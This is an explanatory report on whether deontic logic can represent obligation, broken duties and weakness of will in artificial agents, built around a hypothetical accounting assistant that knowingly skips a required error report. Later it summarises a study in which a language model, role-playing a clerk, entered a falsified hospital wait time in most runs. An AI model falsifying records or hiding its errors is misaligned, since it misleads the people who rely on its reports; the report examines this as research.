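# Can formal logic represent obligation and moral weakness in artificial agents?

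## What would a faithful logic of obligation and moral weakness have to do?

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. The modern subject dates from a 1951 paper by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. Logicians and computer scientists have since used it to write rules of conduct in a notation exact enough for a machine to reason with. More recently, a smaller number of researchers have tried to add moral weakness, in which an agent judges that it ought to do one thing and freely does another. Philosophers call the general failing akrasia, or weakness of will, and have disagreed since Plato about whether and how it is possible.

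The running example is an accounting assistant, a program that keeps a firm's books. One morning it enters a payment twice, finds the error, and judges that it ought to report the error to the finance manager by noon. It also "wants" the task closed without a report, where "wants" means only that some state of the program favours that outcome. At 11:50 it closes the task, knowing that no report can then go out by noon, because it has on record that closing the task locks the file until one o'clock.

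From that description, a good logic should let someone derive that the assistant had an obligation to report and knowingly broke it. By one o'clock the assistant also has an obligation it didn't have at eleven, perhaps to send a late report with an explanation. It may also regret what it did, in the sense that it wishes the outcome were different and believes it could have prevented it. The logic must not let anyone derive that the report was sent, or that the assistant may now do as it likes because it has already broken one rule.

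*Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026), a paper on checking the reasoning of language models with formal logics, states that "violating obligations does not make them vanish." It separates two senses of "ought": what ideally should be the case, and what should be the case once a violation has occurred. For example, an assistant ideally reports by noon, but if it has not reported by one o'clock, it ought to report late. Logicians call this second duty a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that applies once the agent has violated another obligation.

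### The notation

A formal language consists of a fixed set of symbols and a grammar for combining them into formulas. An inference rule permits a step from some formulas to another based only on their form. For example, one rule permits deriving "q" from "if p then q" and "p". A logic also needs a semantics, which specifies the conditions under which each formula is true. Machines can use such systems because a program can apply the rules by matching the forms of formulas, whatever the symbols stand for.

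| Formula | Reading |
|---|---|
| r | the assistant reports the error by noon |
| c | the assistant closes the task at 11:50 |
| ¬r | it is not the case that r |
| O r | it ought to be that r |
| O ¬r | it ought to be that not r (r is forbidden) |
| P r | r is permitted (short for ¬O ¬r) |
| B O r | the assistant believes that it ought to be that r |
| D c | the assistant desires c |

The usual semantics for O relies on possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. In standard deontic logic, the simplest system, O r is true when r holds in every ideal world. The textbook chapter *Deontic Logic* interprets the relation that picks out those worlds as the system of norms in force. For example, the assistant might close the task and send nothing in the actual world, while in the only ideal world it sends its report at 11:30 and meets every other norm. O r and ¬r are then both true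 in the actual world.

Logicians modelled obligation on necessity, but whatever is necessary is true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* explains, whereas obligations often go unmet. If O r ("r is obligatory") implied r, no obligation could be broken. Standard deontic logic avoids this implication but has trouble with what follows when an obligation is broken, which is one of several puzzles known as the paradoxes of obligation.

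O r does not specify whose duty it is or whether anyone is aware of it. Writing B in front adds a believer. The assistant can have a duty it does not recognise, in which case O r is true and B O r is false, or believe in a duty it does not have, in which case B O r is true and O r is false. Huckleberry Finn is a literary example of the second case. He thinks he ought to hand his friend Jim, a runaway slave, over to the authorities, and does not do it. Philosophers count him as weak-willed even though he did the right thing, so a logic of weakness has to compare the act with the agent's own judgement and represent the true obligation separately.

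The most developed notation of this kind is the deontic cognitive event calculus, built at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* (2018) lists its operators for knowledge, belief, desire and intention, and its symbols for events and the states that events start and stop. The calculus's obligation operator pairs a circumstance with an action, because the plain "ought" of standard deontic logic leads to contradictions. The operator also has slots for an agent and for times, so the example would read roughly as "the assistant, at nine o'clock, given that it has found an error, ought to report by noon."

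### Weakness, ignorance, a change of mind and compulsion

Akrasia is free and intentional action against one's better judgement, meaning one's judgement, wise or not, about which option is better overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) gives the definition that Donald Davidson proposed in 1970 and that most later writers start from. An agent who does b acts "incontinently" if the agent does b intentionally, believes that an alternative a is open, and judges that, all things considered, a would be better. The assistant meets these conditions because it closes the task on purpose, a report is still possible at 11:49, and it judges reporting to be better. Because that judgement is moral, this is also a case of moral weakness. Akrasia need not involve a moral judgement, as when a man pours another glass of wine while thinking he should go to bed.

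If the assistant never notices the double entry, or notices it but has no rule requiring it to report errors, it acts from ignorance, not from moral weakness. Socrates held that every apparent case of akrasia is really ignorance, since no one who believes another course of action is better will continue with the present one.

Or suppose that at 11:45 the assistant works out that the bank will reverse the duplicate by itself, and concludes that no report is due. When it closes the task, it acts against the judgement it held at nine but not against any it holds now, so it has only changed its mind. Tappolet's encyclopedia entry *Weakness of Will* explains that this is why philosophers require the act and the judgement to occur at the same time. Following Alfred Mele, the entry uses "strict akratic action" for free, intentional action against a judgement that the agent still holds. An encoding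 without times cannot distinguish the two cases, because both contain the same belief and the same act.

Thero (2024), in *Two Varieties of Akrasia*, defines akrasia without the time condition, requiring only that the agent held the belief before acting. He then distinguishes agents whose desire clouds the belief at the crucial moment from agents who keep the belief clearly in mind and will the act anyway. He counts only the second group as strictly akratic. Thero also notes that, on Aristotle's classification, an agent who felt no regret afterwards might count as vicious rather than weak, though he leaves regret out of his own definition.

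Compulsion is the last condition to distinguish from weakness, and the most awkward one for software. If the operating system closes every open task at 11:50 whatever the assistant outputs, the assistant has not been weak. Yet human weakness need not involve a struggle with an overwhelming force. J. L. Austin describes a diner who calmly, and without losing control of himself, takes two portions of an ice-cream dessert cut to give everyone one. It is less clear what "free" should mean for a program. On a modest reading, the assistant was free if reporting was among the actions open to it and it would have reported had its own weighing of the options come out differently. Gary Watson, whose view Tappolet discusses, would not accept that this is enough. He argued in 1977 that the weak agent is no more able to resist at the time than the compulsive one, and is at fault for never having developed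 ordinary self-control. If he is right, the assistant's fault, and perhaps its makers', arose before 11:50.

### Three standards of faithfulness

People who ask whether a logic "captures" moral weakness often have different tests in mind. The three-way division below is this report's own.

A logic meets the inferential standard of faithfulness if the right conclusions, and only those, follow from the description of a case. It meets the functional standard if its formulas describe states that produce the agent's behaviour. To meet the experiential standard, it must also capture what those states are like for the agent.

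Suppose an auditor writes down O r, B O r, D c and c, adds that c rules out r, and derives that the assistant knowingly broke an obligation and now owes a late report. The derivation is sound, and the encoding meets the inferential standard. An engineer then inspects the program and finds that a housekeeping routine closes any task that has sat idle for ten minutes, and that the sentence "I ought to report this" went into a log that no other part of the program reads. The auditor's formulas fail the functional standard because they fit everything the assistant did without describing what caused it.

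*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) followed up a pilot study in which language models seemed to lose self-control under pressure. It used a questionnaire about choosing between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, scored as a discount rate that rises with impatience. Across seven models, pressure wording raised the rate 2.8-fold in a fresh conversation and 12.6-fold as a follow-up, after the model had already answered once in the same conversation. The researchers concluded that most of the pilot's effect came from models treating a repeated question as a request for a different answer. The pilot's answers were therefore consistent with a loss of self-control, even though most of the effect had another cause.

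An encoding can also fail in the opposite way, by representing the right causes but permitting a wrong conclusion. For example, an assistant might store two items, "report by noon" and "close without a report", and select the one with the greater weight. Formulas for a believed obligation and a desire would pick out exactly the parts that drive its behavior. But if the logic around them is standard deontic logic, "it ought to report" implies "it ought to report or delete the ledger", which nobody wants to accept.

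An encoding might satisfy both standards without settling whether the assistant experiences anything at 11:50. In *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof*, Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar and colleagues (2014), the group that formalised robot akrasia, hold that only persons can suffer real akrasia, because only persons have conscious experience in the full sense; a robot could have at most a purely "intellectual" version. One of the eight conditions in their definition is that desire overrides the belief about duty. In a comment on that condition, reproduced in the lecture slides *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* (Bringsjord and Giancola, 2019), the group writes that human weakness involves a surge of emotion that "we despair of capturing logico-mathematically". The objection from experience is mainly about whether this gap matters, and it does not affect the other two standards.

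### Describing a weak agent and being one

A logic's ability to describe a weak agent does not imply that a machine running that logic can be weak. The auditor's theorem prover runs the logic and derives that the assistant was akratic, but the prover is not akratic itself. Conversely, the assistant might be weak even if it contains no formulas.

It is also easy to describe a machine in logic. The 2014 definition treats a robot as a fixed base with modules installed on it and assigns each module a set of formulas, but it does not require the modules to work by logic inside. The slides of Bringsjord and Giancola reproduce the point that a module could be a neural network and still be described in logical terms, because theorem proving in ordinary first-order logic is enough to simulate any computation. That is correct, but it is equally true of a program that adds up invoices, so a logical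 description cannot show that a machine believes or wants anything. To show that the assistant is weak, one would need to meet at least the functional standard: one state works as its judgement, another works as its desire, and it acts from the desire while the judgement is still in place. Anyone who thinks real weakness has to be felt will ask for the experiential standard too.

A machine might also use the logic to govern its own conduct. If it can act only after proving that the act is permissible, and the mechanism works, it cannot violate the obligations it has derived. It could show moral weakness only if it had a second way to act that bypassed the proof.

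### What the logic is for

The oldest practical motive for this work is to close off that second route. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, proposed that robots perform only actions "that can be proved ethically permissible in a human-selected deontic logic". They wanted to prove that robots take only permissible actions and perform all their relevant obligations, subject to ties and conflicts among the actions available. Their setting was a hospital intensive care unit, where a robot's wrong act could kill someone. The case for proof over testing is that a robot can pass every trial and still misbehave on the next occasion. But a proof applies to the robot only as far as the formulas correctly describe the robot, the ward and the ethical code. The work also has a commercial motive. *Obligation-Producing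 Actions* (2026), which models how actions create new obligations, argues that formal models support verification, consistency checks and the reliable execution of legal agreements.

The newer motive for such a logic is to detect moral weakness. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) points out that an agent that can say an act is wrong and then does it has a different fault from one that does not know better, and that tests of what a model says it values will miss the difference. One of the paper's scenarios closely resembles the accounting assistant's. Dana, a hospital clerk, has to enter an average emergency-room wait of thirty-eight minutes, but a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers, depends on a figure below thirty. When the researcher asked a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, which option Dana should choose, it consistently picked the honest entry. When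 he cast the model as Dana, it entered twenty-nine minutes in 20 of 32 runs. He asked the two questions in separate calls, so the result shows a model acting against a judgement it gives elsewhere. It does not establish whether the model still held that judgement when it chose the false figure, as strict akrasia requires.

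## How can a logic represent obligations that are broken or that conflict?

McNamara and Prakken recount in *Introduction* that deontic logic began as a special case of modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. Standard deontic logic still reflects that origin. It keeps all of ordinary propositional logic (the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if") and adds three principles about the obligation operator O.

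| Principle | Formula | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution axiom | O(p → q) → (O p → O q) | If it ought to be that q holds if p does, and it ought to be that p, then it ought to be that q |
| No-conflicts axiom | O p → ¬O ¬p | Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden |
| Necessitation rule | if p is a theorem, so is O p | Every logical truth is obligatory |

The arrow in "p → q" is the material conditional, so the formula is false only when p is true and q is false. It is therefore true whenever p is false, regardless of q. This feature causes much of the trouble described below.

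In the ideal-worlds semantics, each world has its own set of ideal worlds. The distribution axiom holds because m is true in any ideal world where r → m and r are both true. The no-conflicts axiom requires the extra condition that every world has at least one ideal world. If O r and O ¬r were both true, r and ¬r would both be true in that ideal world, which is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry *Deontic Logic* treats the necessitation rule mainly as a technical convenience. The rule has the odd result that something is always obligatory, even in a universe with no agents.

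Distribution and necessitation together yield the principle of inheritance: if p logically implies q, then O p implies O q. By inheritance, "it ought to report" implies "it ought to report or delete the ledger", a version of Alf Ross's 1941 puzzle about mailing or burning a letter. Arthur Prior's Good Samaritan puzzle of 1958 also depends on inheritance. Suppose it ought to be that the assistant made a duplicate entry and corrects it. By inheritance, it ought to be that the assistant made a duplicate entry. Some philosophers defend inheritance by saying that the duty to correct is really conditional: given the duplicate, the assistant ought to correct it, but standard deontic logic has no good way to write that conditional.

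Alan Anderson and Stig Kanger independently built the same logic by defining obligation in terms of necessity. Anderson's version has a symbol, s, for "a violation has occurred", and defines O r as "necessarily, if not r, then s". If whatever is necessary is true, O r and ¬r together imply s, so a program could raise a flag as soon as noon passes without a report. But the flag doesn't indicate what to do next. Every theorem of standard deontic logic is also a theorem of Anderson's system, so the system has the same paradoxes.

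### Can norms be true or false?

The ideal-worlds semantics assumes that "the assistant ought to report" is true or false. The finance manager's instruction, "Report errors by noon", is a command, and many philosophers have held that commands and evaluations are neither true nor false. Jørgensen's dilemma is that, on the usual account, only sentences with truth values can follow from one another, yet anyone can infer "report this error" from "report every error" and "this is an error". The question is older than deontic logic, and *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?* traces it to a 1913 essay by Henri Poincaré, who observed that an argument with an imperative conclusion needs at least one imperative premise.

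The usual reply distinguishes a norm from a statement about norms. An official can create a permission by saying "You may park here for one hour", and a passer-by can use the same words to report an existing one. Likewise, the manager's instruction creates a norm, and the auditor describes that norm, truly or falsely, by writing "under the firm's rules, the assistant ought to report by noon". On this view, O r stands for the auditor's statement.

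The reply gives deontic logic a subject matter, but it doesn't explain how a body of rules comes to require anything. If the firm's rules require p and also require q, possible-worlds semantics implies that they require p and q together, regardless of the rules' content. This implication is hard to defend when rules conflict.

### Chisholm's paradox

In 1963 Roderick Chisholm described a man, Jones, who ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them. He does not go. These four claims seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others.

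The accounting assistant can face the same situation as Jones. Let r stand, as before, for "the assistant reports the error by noon", and let m stand for "the assistant marks the error as reported on time", which it can do only when it updates the ledger in the afternoon. The assistant ought to report the error by noon. If it does, it ought to mark the error as reported on time. If it does not, it ought not to mark the error that way, because the entry would be false. The most literal translation of this case into standard deontic logic produces a contradiction in four steps.

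| Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O r | premise |
| 2 | O(r → m) | premise |
| 3 | ¬r → O ¬m | premise |
| 4 | ¬r | premise |
| 5 | O r → O m | line 2 and the distribution axiom |
| 6 | O m | lines 1 and 5 |
| 7 | O ¬m | lines 3 and 4 |
| 8 | ¬O ¬m | line 6 and the no-conflicts axiom |

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other. In classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction, so an auditor who fed these premises to a theorem prover could prove that the report was sent. This encoding therefore fails the inferential standard completely.

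The contradiction might come from the translation, which treats the two conditional duties differently. In line 2, O governs the whole conditional, while in line 3 it governs only the second part. If the auditor gives both the form of line 2, the third premise becomes O(¬r → ¬m) and the contradiction disappears. But the new premise adds nothing, because it already follows from O r. Whenever r is true, ¬r → ¬m is true by the rule for material conditionals, so O r implies O(¬r → ¬m) by inheritance. The same reasoning yields O(¬r → m), and even that it ought to be that if the assistant fails to report, it deletes the ledger.

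Giving both duties the form of line 3 also fails. The second premise becomes r → O m, which follows from ¬r alone, as does "if the assistant reports, it ought to delete the ledger". In English, the four sentences are consistent and independent of one another, but every translation into standard deontic logic loses one of these properties.

Van Fraassen (1972) raised the same difficulty about theft and restitution. If stealing is forbidden, "it ought to be that if someone steals, they do B" is true for any B, so this formula cannot express a specific duty to make amends. The other formula, "if someone steals, then they ought to do B", leads to a contradiction when someone steals and B ought not to be done.

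Another quick response is to drop the no-conflicts axiom, so that lines 6 and 7 can both hold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives several objections to this. The assistant does not seem to face a dilemma about the ledger, since it has missed a deadline and should not lie about it. Without the axiom, the logic still derives a dilemma, and from any dilemma it derives that everything is obligatory. It also still produces the pragmatic oddity. Suppose the assistant has failed to report by noon and ought to apologise for that. Standard deontic logic combines this obligation with O r and derives that the assistant ought to report by noon and apologise for not having done so.

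James Forrester's "gentle murder" (1984) sharpens the difficulty. Doe ought not to kill his mother, but if he does, he ought to kill her gently. Suppose he will kill her. If that fact is enough to trigger the conditional duty, he ought to kill her gently. Killing her gently implies killing her, so by inheritance he ought to kill her. Here the same act breaks the first duty and meets the second, whereas in Chisholm's case staying at home breaks the first and not announcing a visit meets the second.

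### Ranking the worlds

The most influential repair is to give conditional obligation its own symbol. O(m/r) means "given r, it ought to be that m". Like the conditional probability it resembles in notation, it is not a compound of a separate "if" and "ought". Bengt Hansson's 1969 paper supplied a semantics that ranks worlds from better to worse instead of dividing them into ideal and non-ideal. According to Parent, the paper seems to be the first in print to use such rankings explicitly for this purpose. David Lewis developed related systems in the 1970s.

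O(m/r) is true when m holds in all the best of the worlds where r holds. An unconditional duty, O r, is true when r holds in all the best worlds overall. Reporting and marking can each happen or not, which gives four kinds of world. The auditor might rank them as follows.

| Rank | World | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | r, m | reports, and marks the error as reported on time |
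| 2 | r, ¬m | reports, but leaves the ledger unmarked |
| 3 | ¬r, ¬m | does not report, and leaves the ledger unmarked |
| 4 (worst) | ¬r, m | does not report, and marks the error as reported on time |

O r is true because the assistant reports in the top world. O(m/r) is true because the better of the two worlds with a report, 1 and 2, contains m. O(¬m/¬r) is true because the better of the two worlds without a report has no false entry. If the actual world is 3 or 4, ¬r is also true, so all four sentences are true together and therefore consistent.

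The sentences are also independent, meaning that none is a consequence of the others. Swapping worlds 3 and 4 makes only O(¬m/¬r) false. Swapping worlds 1 and 2 makes only O(m/r) false, and moving world 3 to the top makes only O r false. If world 1 is the actual world, only ¬r is false.

The ranking also resolves Forrester's case, as long as the fact that Doe kills his mother does not automatically create an unconditional duty to kill her gently. The best worlds contain no killing, and among the worlds in which Doe kills his mother, those with gentler killings rank higher. This does not imply that he ought to kill her.

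In *An Analysis of Hansson's Dyadic Deontic Logic*, Spohn (1975) gave axioms for Hansson's system and proved that they yield exactly the formulas that are valid under Hansson's semantics. He also proved the system decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether any given formula is valid. Spohn defended Hansson against two objections but thought that one real inadequacy remained. The robot calculus from Rensselaer shares the basic idea that a duty should be stated together with the condition under which it applies.

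### From conditional duties to actual ones

At one o'clock the assistant has not reported the error. The auditor knows that, given no report, it ought not to mark the error as reported on time. Hansson's semantics does not let him infer the unconditional obligation not to mark it, O ¬m. That formula is a claim about the best worlds overall. World 1 is still the best world whatever the assistant has actually done, and in world 1 the assistant marks the error, so O m is true instead.

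Logicians describe the problem in terms of two rules for detaching an unconditional duty from a conditional one:

- **Factual detachment:** from p and O(q/p), infer O q.
- **Deontic detachment:** from O p and O(q/p), infer O q.

Chisholm's example shows that a logic that accepts both deontic and factual detachment without restriction produces a conflict. Deontic detachment gives O m, since the assistant ought to report and, if it reports, ought to mark the error. Factual detachment gives O ¬m, since the assistant has not reported and, if it does not report, ought not to mark the error. Hansson's ranking validates deontic detachment but not factual detachment.

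A conditional duty that never becomes an actual duty is of little use to an agent deciding what to do. Defenders of the ranking approach therefore often accept factual detachment once the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can still change it. At 11:30 the assistant can still bring about any of the four worlds, and the best is the one in which it reports and marks. After noon, it can no longer bring about worlds 1 and 2. World 3 is the better of the remaining two, so the assistant now ought not to mark the error.

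This fits the example well, but only if the logic keeps track of time. An obligation that depends on the worlds still open at one o'clock cannot be an obligation to have reported by noon, because the assistant reported by noon in none of those worlds. Not reporting even counts as obligatory then, in the trivial sense that it holds in every open world. To record the violation, the auditor has to write that *at 11:30* the assistant ought to report and that it then failed to.

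The rival camp keeps factual detachment and rejects deontic detachment. Its members read "if the assistant does not report, it ought not to mark the error" as an "if" stronger than the material conditional, followed by an ordinary "ought". They usually take this "if" from the logic of counterfactuals, which are sentences about what would be true if something else were. Mott's *On Chisholm's paradox* (1973) takes the lesson of the paradox to be that our duties depend on "the best world we can 'get to' from this world", not on a perfect one. The counterfactual reading makes Chisholm's sentences consistent and independent, and gives the two conditional duties the same form. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this reading among the most plausible solutions, though it still generates the pragmatic oddity.

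Its more serious weakness is that it can detach a duty too early. Suppose it is true at 11:45 that the assistant will not report. Unrestricted factual detachment then implies that the assistant must already act as suits an agent that has not reported, even though it can still report and should. Judith DeCew objected along these lines that a condition must be settled, not just true, before anyone may detach the duty. Loewer and Belzer, in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, reviewed both kinds of conditional operator and concluded that each "captures only a part of O's personality", where O is the obligation operator.

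José Carmo and Andrew Jones tried to have both by distinguishing ideal from actual obligations. The assistant's ideal obligation is to report the error and mark it in the ledger. Once it is settled that there will be no report, its actual obligation is to leave the ledger unmarked. The two conclusions no longer contradict each other because they contain different operators. The system can also express violations while avoiding the pragmatic oddity, a combination that earlier solutions had struggled to achieve.

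But in their system an agent's own decisions help determine what is fixed. If the assistant has decided at 11:45 to close the task, its actual duty is already that of an agent that will not report, even though it could still change its mind. The encyclopedia objects that nobody should be able to escape a duty by forming the intention to break it. This objection is especially strong in cases of moral weakness, because a weak agent has settled on the wrong act while the right one is still available, which is when its duty to do the right one most needs to apply. Carmo and Jones could answer that the ideal duty remains, but they would then have to explain why the assistant should be guided by a merely ideal "ought".

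### When obligations conflict

A broken obligation involves one duty that an agent fails to meet, while in a conflict no course of action meets every duty. Suppose that on the morning of the error, a compliance officer puts the account under investigation and forbids the assistant to send any message about it before evening. The manager's rule requires a report by noon, and the officer's order forbids one. If both are in force, O r and O ¬r are both true.

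Standard deontic logic treats it as a contradiction for both r and ¬r to be obligatory. Hansson's ranking also rules this out, at least where there is a best world, because r and ¬r cannot both be true in that world. People do write rulebooks with conflicting rules, so the dispute is over whether both rules can generate genuine obligations. One argument that they can is that people who settle a dilemma often regret the duty they left undone.

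Removing the no-conflicts axiom is not enough, because any conflict then makes everything obligatory. Let d stand for "the assistant deletes the ledger". O r implies O(r ∨ d), "it ought to report or delete the ledger", by inheritance. Combined with O ¬r, this gives O((r ∨ d) ∧ ¬r). The only way to satisfy "report or delete" without reporting is to delete, so O d follows. The same argument works for any act in place of d, a result logicians call deontic explosion.

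A logic can stop the explosion by restricting one of the principles that produce it. It can give up aggregation (the step from O p and O q to O(p ∧ q)), weaken inheritance, or use a non-classical negation under which a contradiction no longer implies everything. The Stanford entry warns that each of these restrictions may block too many inferences. Suppose the assistant also has two duties unrelated to the investigation. It ought to back up the ledger, and it ought to be that if it backs up the ledger, it logs the backup. In a logic that gives up aggregation altogether, these duties no longer imply that the assistant ought to log the backup.

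Bernard Williams argued that moral conflicts are possible and proposed to accommodate them by rejecting aggregation. In *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, Beirlaen (2011) accepts Williams's account of conflict but calls the remedy too crude, because it blocks aggregation even for duties that don't conflict. Adaptive logics, a more recent family, are meant to be more precise. They apply the standard principles by default and suspend them only for obligations that the premises show to be in conflict.

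Permitting aggregation whenever the combined content is consistent doesn't prevent the explosion, because "report or delete the ledger, and do not report" is consistent. Nor can a logic simply ban combining an "or" with a "not", because some good inferences do the same. If the firm's rule had been "tell the manager or the auditor", and the compliance officer had forbidden telling the manager, the assistant ought to tell the auditor.

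In the good case the "or" is part of the rule, but in the bad case inheritance has added "or delete the ledger" to a rule that didn't contain it. Van der Torre and Tan therefore divide reasoning about obligations into two phases. In the first phase, one may combine obligations if the result is consistent, but may not weaken them. In the second, one may weaken them but no longer combine them. "Tell the auditor" can still be derived, because it requires only a combination followed by a weakening. "Delete the ledger" cannot, because it requires a weakening before the combination.

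### Starting from the rules

Van Fraassen had reached a similar result in 1973 by starting from the commands in force. He proposed that O p is true when some world with p fulfils a set of these commands that no world without p fulfils in full. In the conflict over the report, a world with a report fulfils the manager's rule, and no world without one does, so O r is true. The officer's order makes O ¬r true in the same way. O(r ∧ ¬r) is false because r and ¬r are not both true in any world. O d is also false, because for any world in which the assistant deletes the ledger, there is another in which it fulfils the same commands without deleting anything.

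John Horty recognised that van Fraassen's sketch closely resembled work on default rules in computer science. A default rule allows a conclusion unless something blocks it. For example, "this is a bird" supports "it flies" until one learns that the bird is a penguin. Such reasoning is non-monotonic, meaning that new information can remove conclusions as well as add them. Conflicting defaults can produce several "extensions", each a set of conclusions reached by applying as many defaults as possible without contradiction.

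The assistant's morning can be written as four defaults. An error is a reason to report (r). The investigation is a reason not to (¬r). The end of the month is a reason to back up the ledger (b), and a backup is a reason to log it (l). Because the assistant cannot act on both of the reasons about reporting, there are two extensions:

| Extension | Conclusions |
|---|---|
| The one that follows the manager's rule | r, b, l |
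| The one that follows the officer's order | ¬r, b, l |

The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* describes two ways of deriving obligations from such a structure. On the first, anything that at least one extension supports is obligatory, so the assistant ought to report and ought not to report, which is a true dilemma. On the second, only what every extension supports is obligatory. The conflict then disappears because the assistant has neither duty, although it still ought to either report or not report. Both readings keep the duty to log the backup, and neither yields a duty to delete the ledger.

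If conflicting duties are read as both standing, an auditor would find a violation whatever the assistant does, but if they are read as cancelling out, the auditor would find none. Neither result by itself indicates moral weakness, which depends on the assistant's own judgement. The assistant's desire to close the task, D c, does not create such a conflict because it is not a duty.

Many apparent conflicts are resolved because one duty outweighs the other. A person who has promised to meet a friend for lunch ought to take their child to hospital instead if the child starts choking. Philosophers distinguish a "prima facie" obligation, which a single consideration creates on its own, from the obligation that holds once everything has been weighed. Standard deontic logic can then be used to represent the final obligations, with the weighing done beforehand. Horty's framework can represent the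 weighing itself by ranking the defaults. If the officer's order outranks the manager's rule, only the extension with ¬r remains, and the assistant does nothing wrong by staying silent.

Logicians have also tried to use non-monotonic reasoning on Chisholm's paradox. Daniel Bonevac's 1998 proposal gives factual detachment precedence over deontic detachment, so the four premises support O ¬m but no longer O m. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that this can distinguish an obligation that an agent has violated from one that a stronger consideration has defeated. The officer's order would excuse the assistant from reporting, but closing the task at 11:50 does not. A logic that treats a failure as one more exception to the rule may not represent the violation that the auditor wanted to find.

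Some conflicts arise only from circumstances. The assistant might have to report the error and finish the payroll by noon, but have time for only one. The two duties do not contradict each other, so the no-conflicts axiom permits O r together with O y, where y stands for finishing the payroll. Aggregation then gives O(r ∧ y). If "ought" implies "can", the assistant must be able to do both, which it cannot. A deontic logic for agents with limited time has to deal with this case at least as often as with directly opposed commands.

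### Input/output logic

In a series of papers from 2000 onwards, David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre further developed the idea of starting from the rules. In their input/output logic, a norm is a pair consisting of a condition and a result, rather than a formula with a truth value. The logic is a procedure that takes facts as input and gives obligations as output. This makes Jørgensen's dilemma much less of a problem, because the procedure does not depend on norms being true.

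For the assistant, the norms would be (error found, r), (r, m) and (¬r, ¬m). The auditor enters the facts that the assistant found an error and did not report it (¬r). The norms whose conditions match these facts yield r and ¬m. The output r conflicts with the input ¬r, which shows that a norm was violated. This is not a contradiction, because the output lists what the norms require, not what happened.

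Some versions of the logic add a rule that feeds outputs back in as inputs, which amounts to deontic detachment. The output r then triggers (r, m), and the procedure makes both m and ¬m obligatory. Makinson and van der Torre dealt with this in 2001 by adding constraints. To find out what the assistant should do now, the auditor sets aside the norms whose results are incompatible with the facts. The norm (error found, r) is set aside, so nothing triggers (r, m), and ¬m remains. The auditor has to run the procedure once with the constraints, for guidance, and once without them, to detect the violation.

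Input/output logic loses expressive power because it defines an obligation as an output, and it is unclear how to place an output inside a larger formula. The Stanford entry gives the example of someone believing that murder is wrong. The analysis of weakness needs B O r, "the assistant believes that it ought to report", and there is no obvious way to write this in input/output logic. It is also unclear how to combine the procedure with the existing logics of knowledge and agency. Hansson's conditional obligations, by contrast, are ordinary sentences, true or false at a world, so one can put a belief operator in front of them.

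### Agreement and dispute among logicians

Nearly all deontic logicians now accept Chisholm's point that standard deontic logic cannot faithfully express what someone ought to do after breaking a rule, however it combines a one-place O with the material conditional. They also have systems that avoid this failure by ranking worlds and recording times. In such a system, the auditor can derive that the assistant had a duty to report, that it broke that duty, and that it then ought not to falsify the ledger. He cannot derive that the report was sent, or that the assistant may now do as it likes. By the inferential standard, this is a large improvement on a logic in which the four premises prove everything.

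The standard for judging these logics has become more exact. Carmo and Jones drew up nine requirements for a solution to Chisholm's paradox. Parent and van der Torre (2017) later listed ten properties that they consider desirable in any method of reasoning about norms, including factual detachment, the detection of violations, and tolerance of inconsistency. With such lists, logicians can test a logic on each point separately instead of relying on a general sense that it "gets the case right". But they disagree about what belongs on the lists. For example, Parent and van der Torre include factual detachment, which Hansson's semantics does not validate.

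Some of the remaining disputes are as much about morality as about logic. Whether O r and O ¬r can both be true depends on whether there are real moral dilemmas, and no formal result can show whether there are. Others are about language, such as whether "ought" has an ideal and an actual sense, as Carmo and Jones propose, or a single sense that applies at different times.

Appealing to time also does not resolve every case. Suppose the ledger ought to contain no duplicate entries, but if it contains one, the duplicate ought to carry a warning flag. Both duties apply at the same moment. The assistant could still delete the duplicate and no deadline has passed, so the auditor cannot say that the second duty has replaced the first. Logicians who want a single treatment of all broken obligations count such examples against the temporal solutions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves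 open the possibility that different versions of the paradox need different solutions.

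## What happens when obligations are built into working machines?

Hansson's ranking of worlds defines when a conditional duty holds. A machine also needs a program that can work this out in time to act, and a way to connect the result to its actions. Engineers have tried defining a deontic logic inside a general theorem prover, having a separate reasoner vet the actions of a learning agent, and deriving the duties themselves from a moral theory.

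### Defining a deontic logic inside a theorem prover

*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents LogiKEy, a framework in which users define a deontic logic in higher-order logic, which can quantify over properties and functions as well as objects. Existing theorem provers already handle higher-order logic, so users do not need to write a new prover for the deontic logic they choose. Writing a prover is slow, specialist work, and logicians do not agree on which deontic logic deserves one.

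Their worked example is system E, a conditional deontic logic in Hansson's tradition. The embedding goes as follows:

1. Worlds become ordinary objects, and a sentence such as r becomes a function that returns "true" or "false" for each world.
2. A new symbol, R, compares worlds, so that R(w, v) means that w is at least as good as v.
3. O(m/r) becomes an abbreviation for a statement about worlds: if w is an r-world, and w is at least as good as every r-world, then m is true in w.

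The whole definition takes about thirty lines in Isabelle/HOL, a widely used proof assistant. The user can then type deontic formulas, and the software expands them in the background. To switch to a different logic, the user replaces those lines and keeps the provers.

Benzmüller and colleagues cite a proof that the embedding is "faithful", meaning that a formula is valid in system E exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic. This sense of the word is narrower than any of the three standards of faithfulness used in this report. It guarantees that the software computes system E correctly, but not that system E describes obligation correctly.

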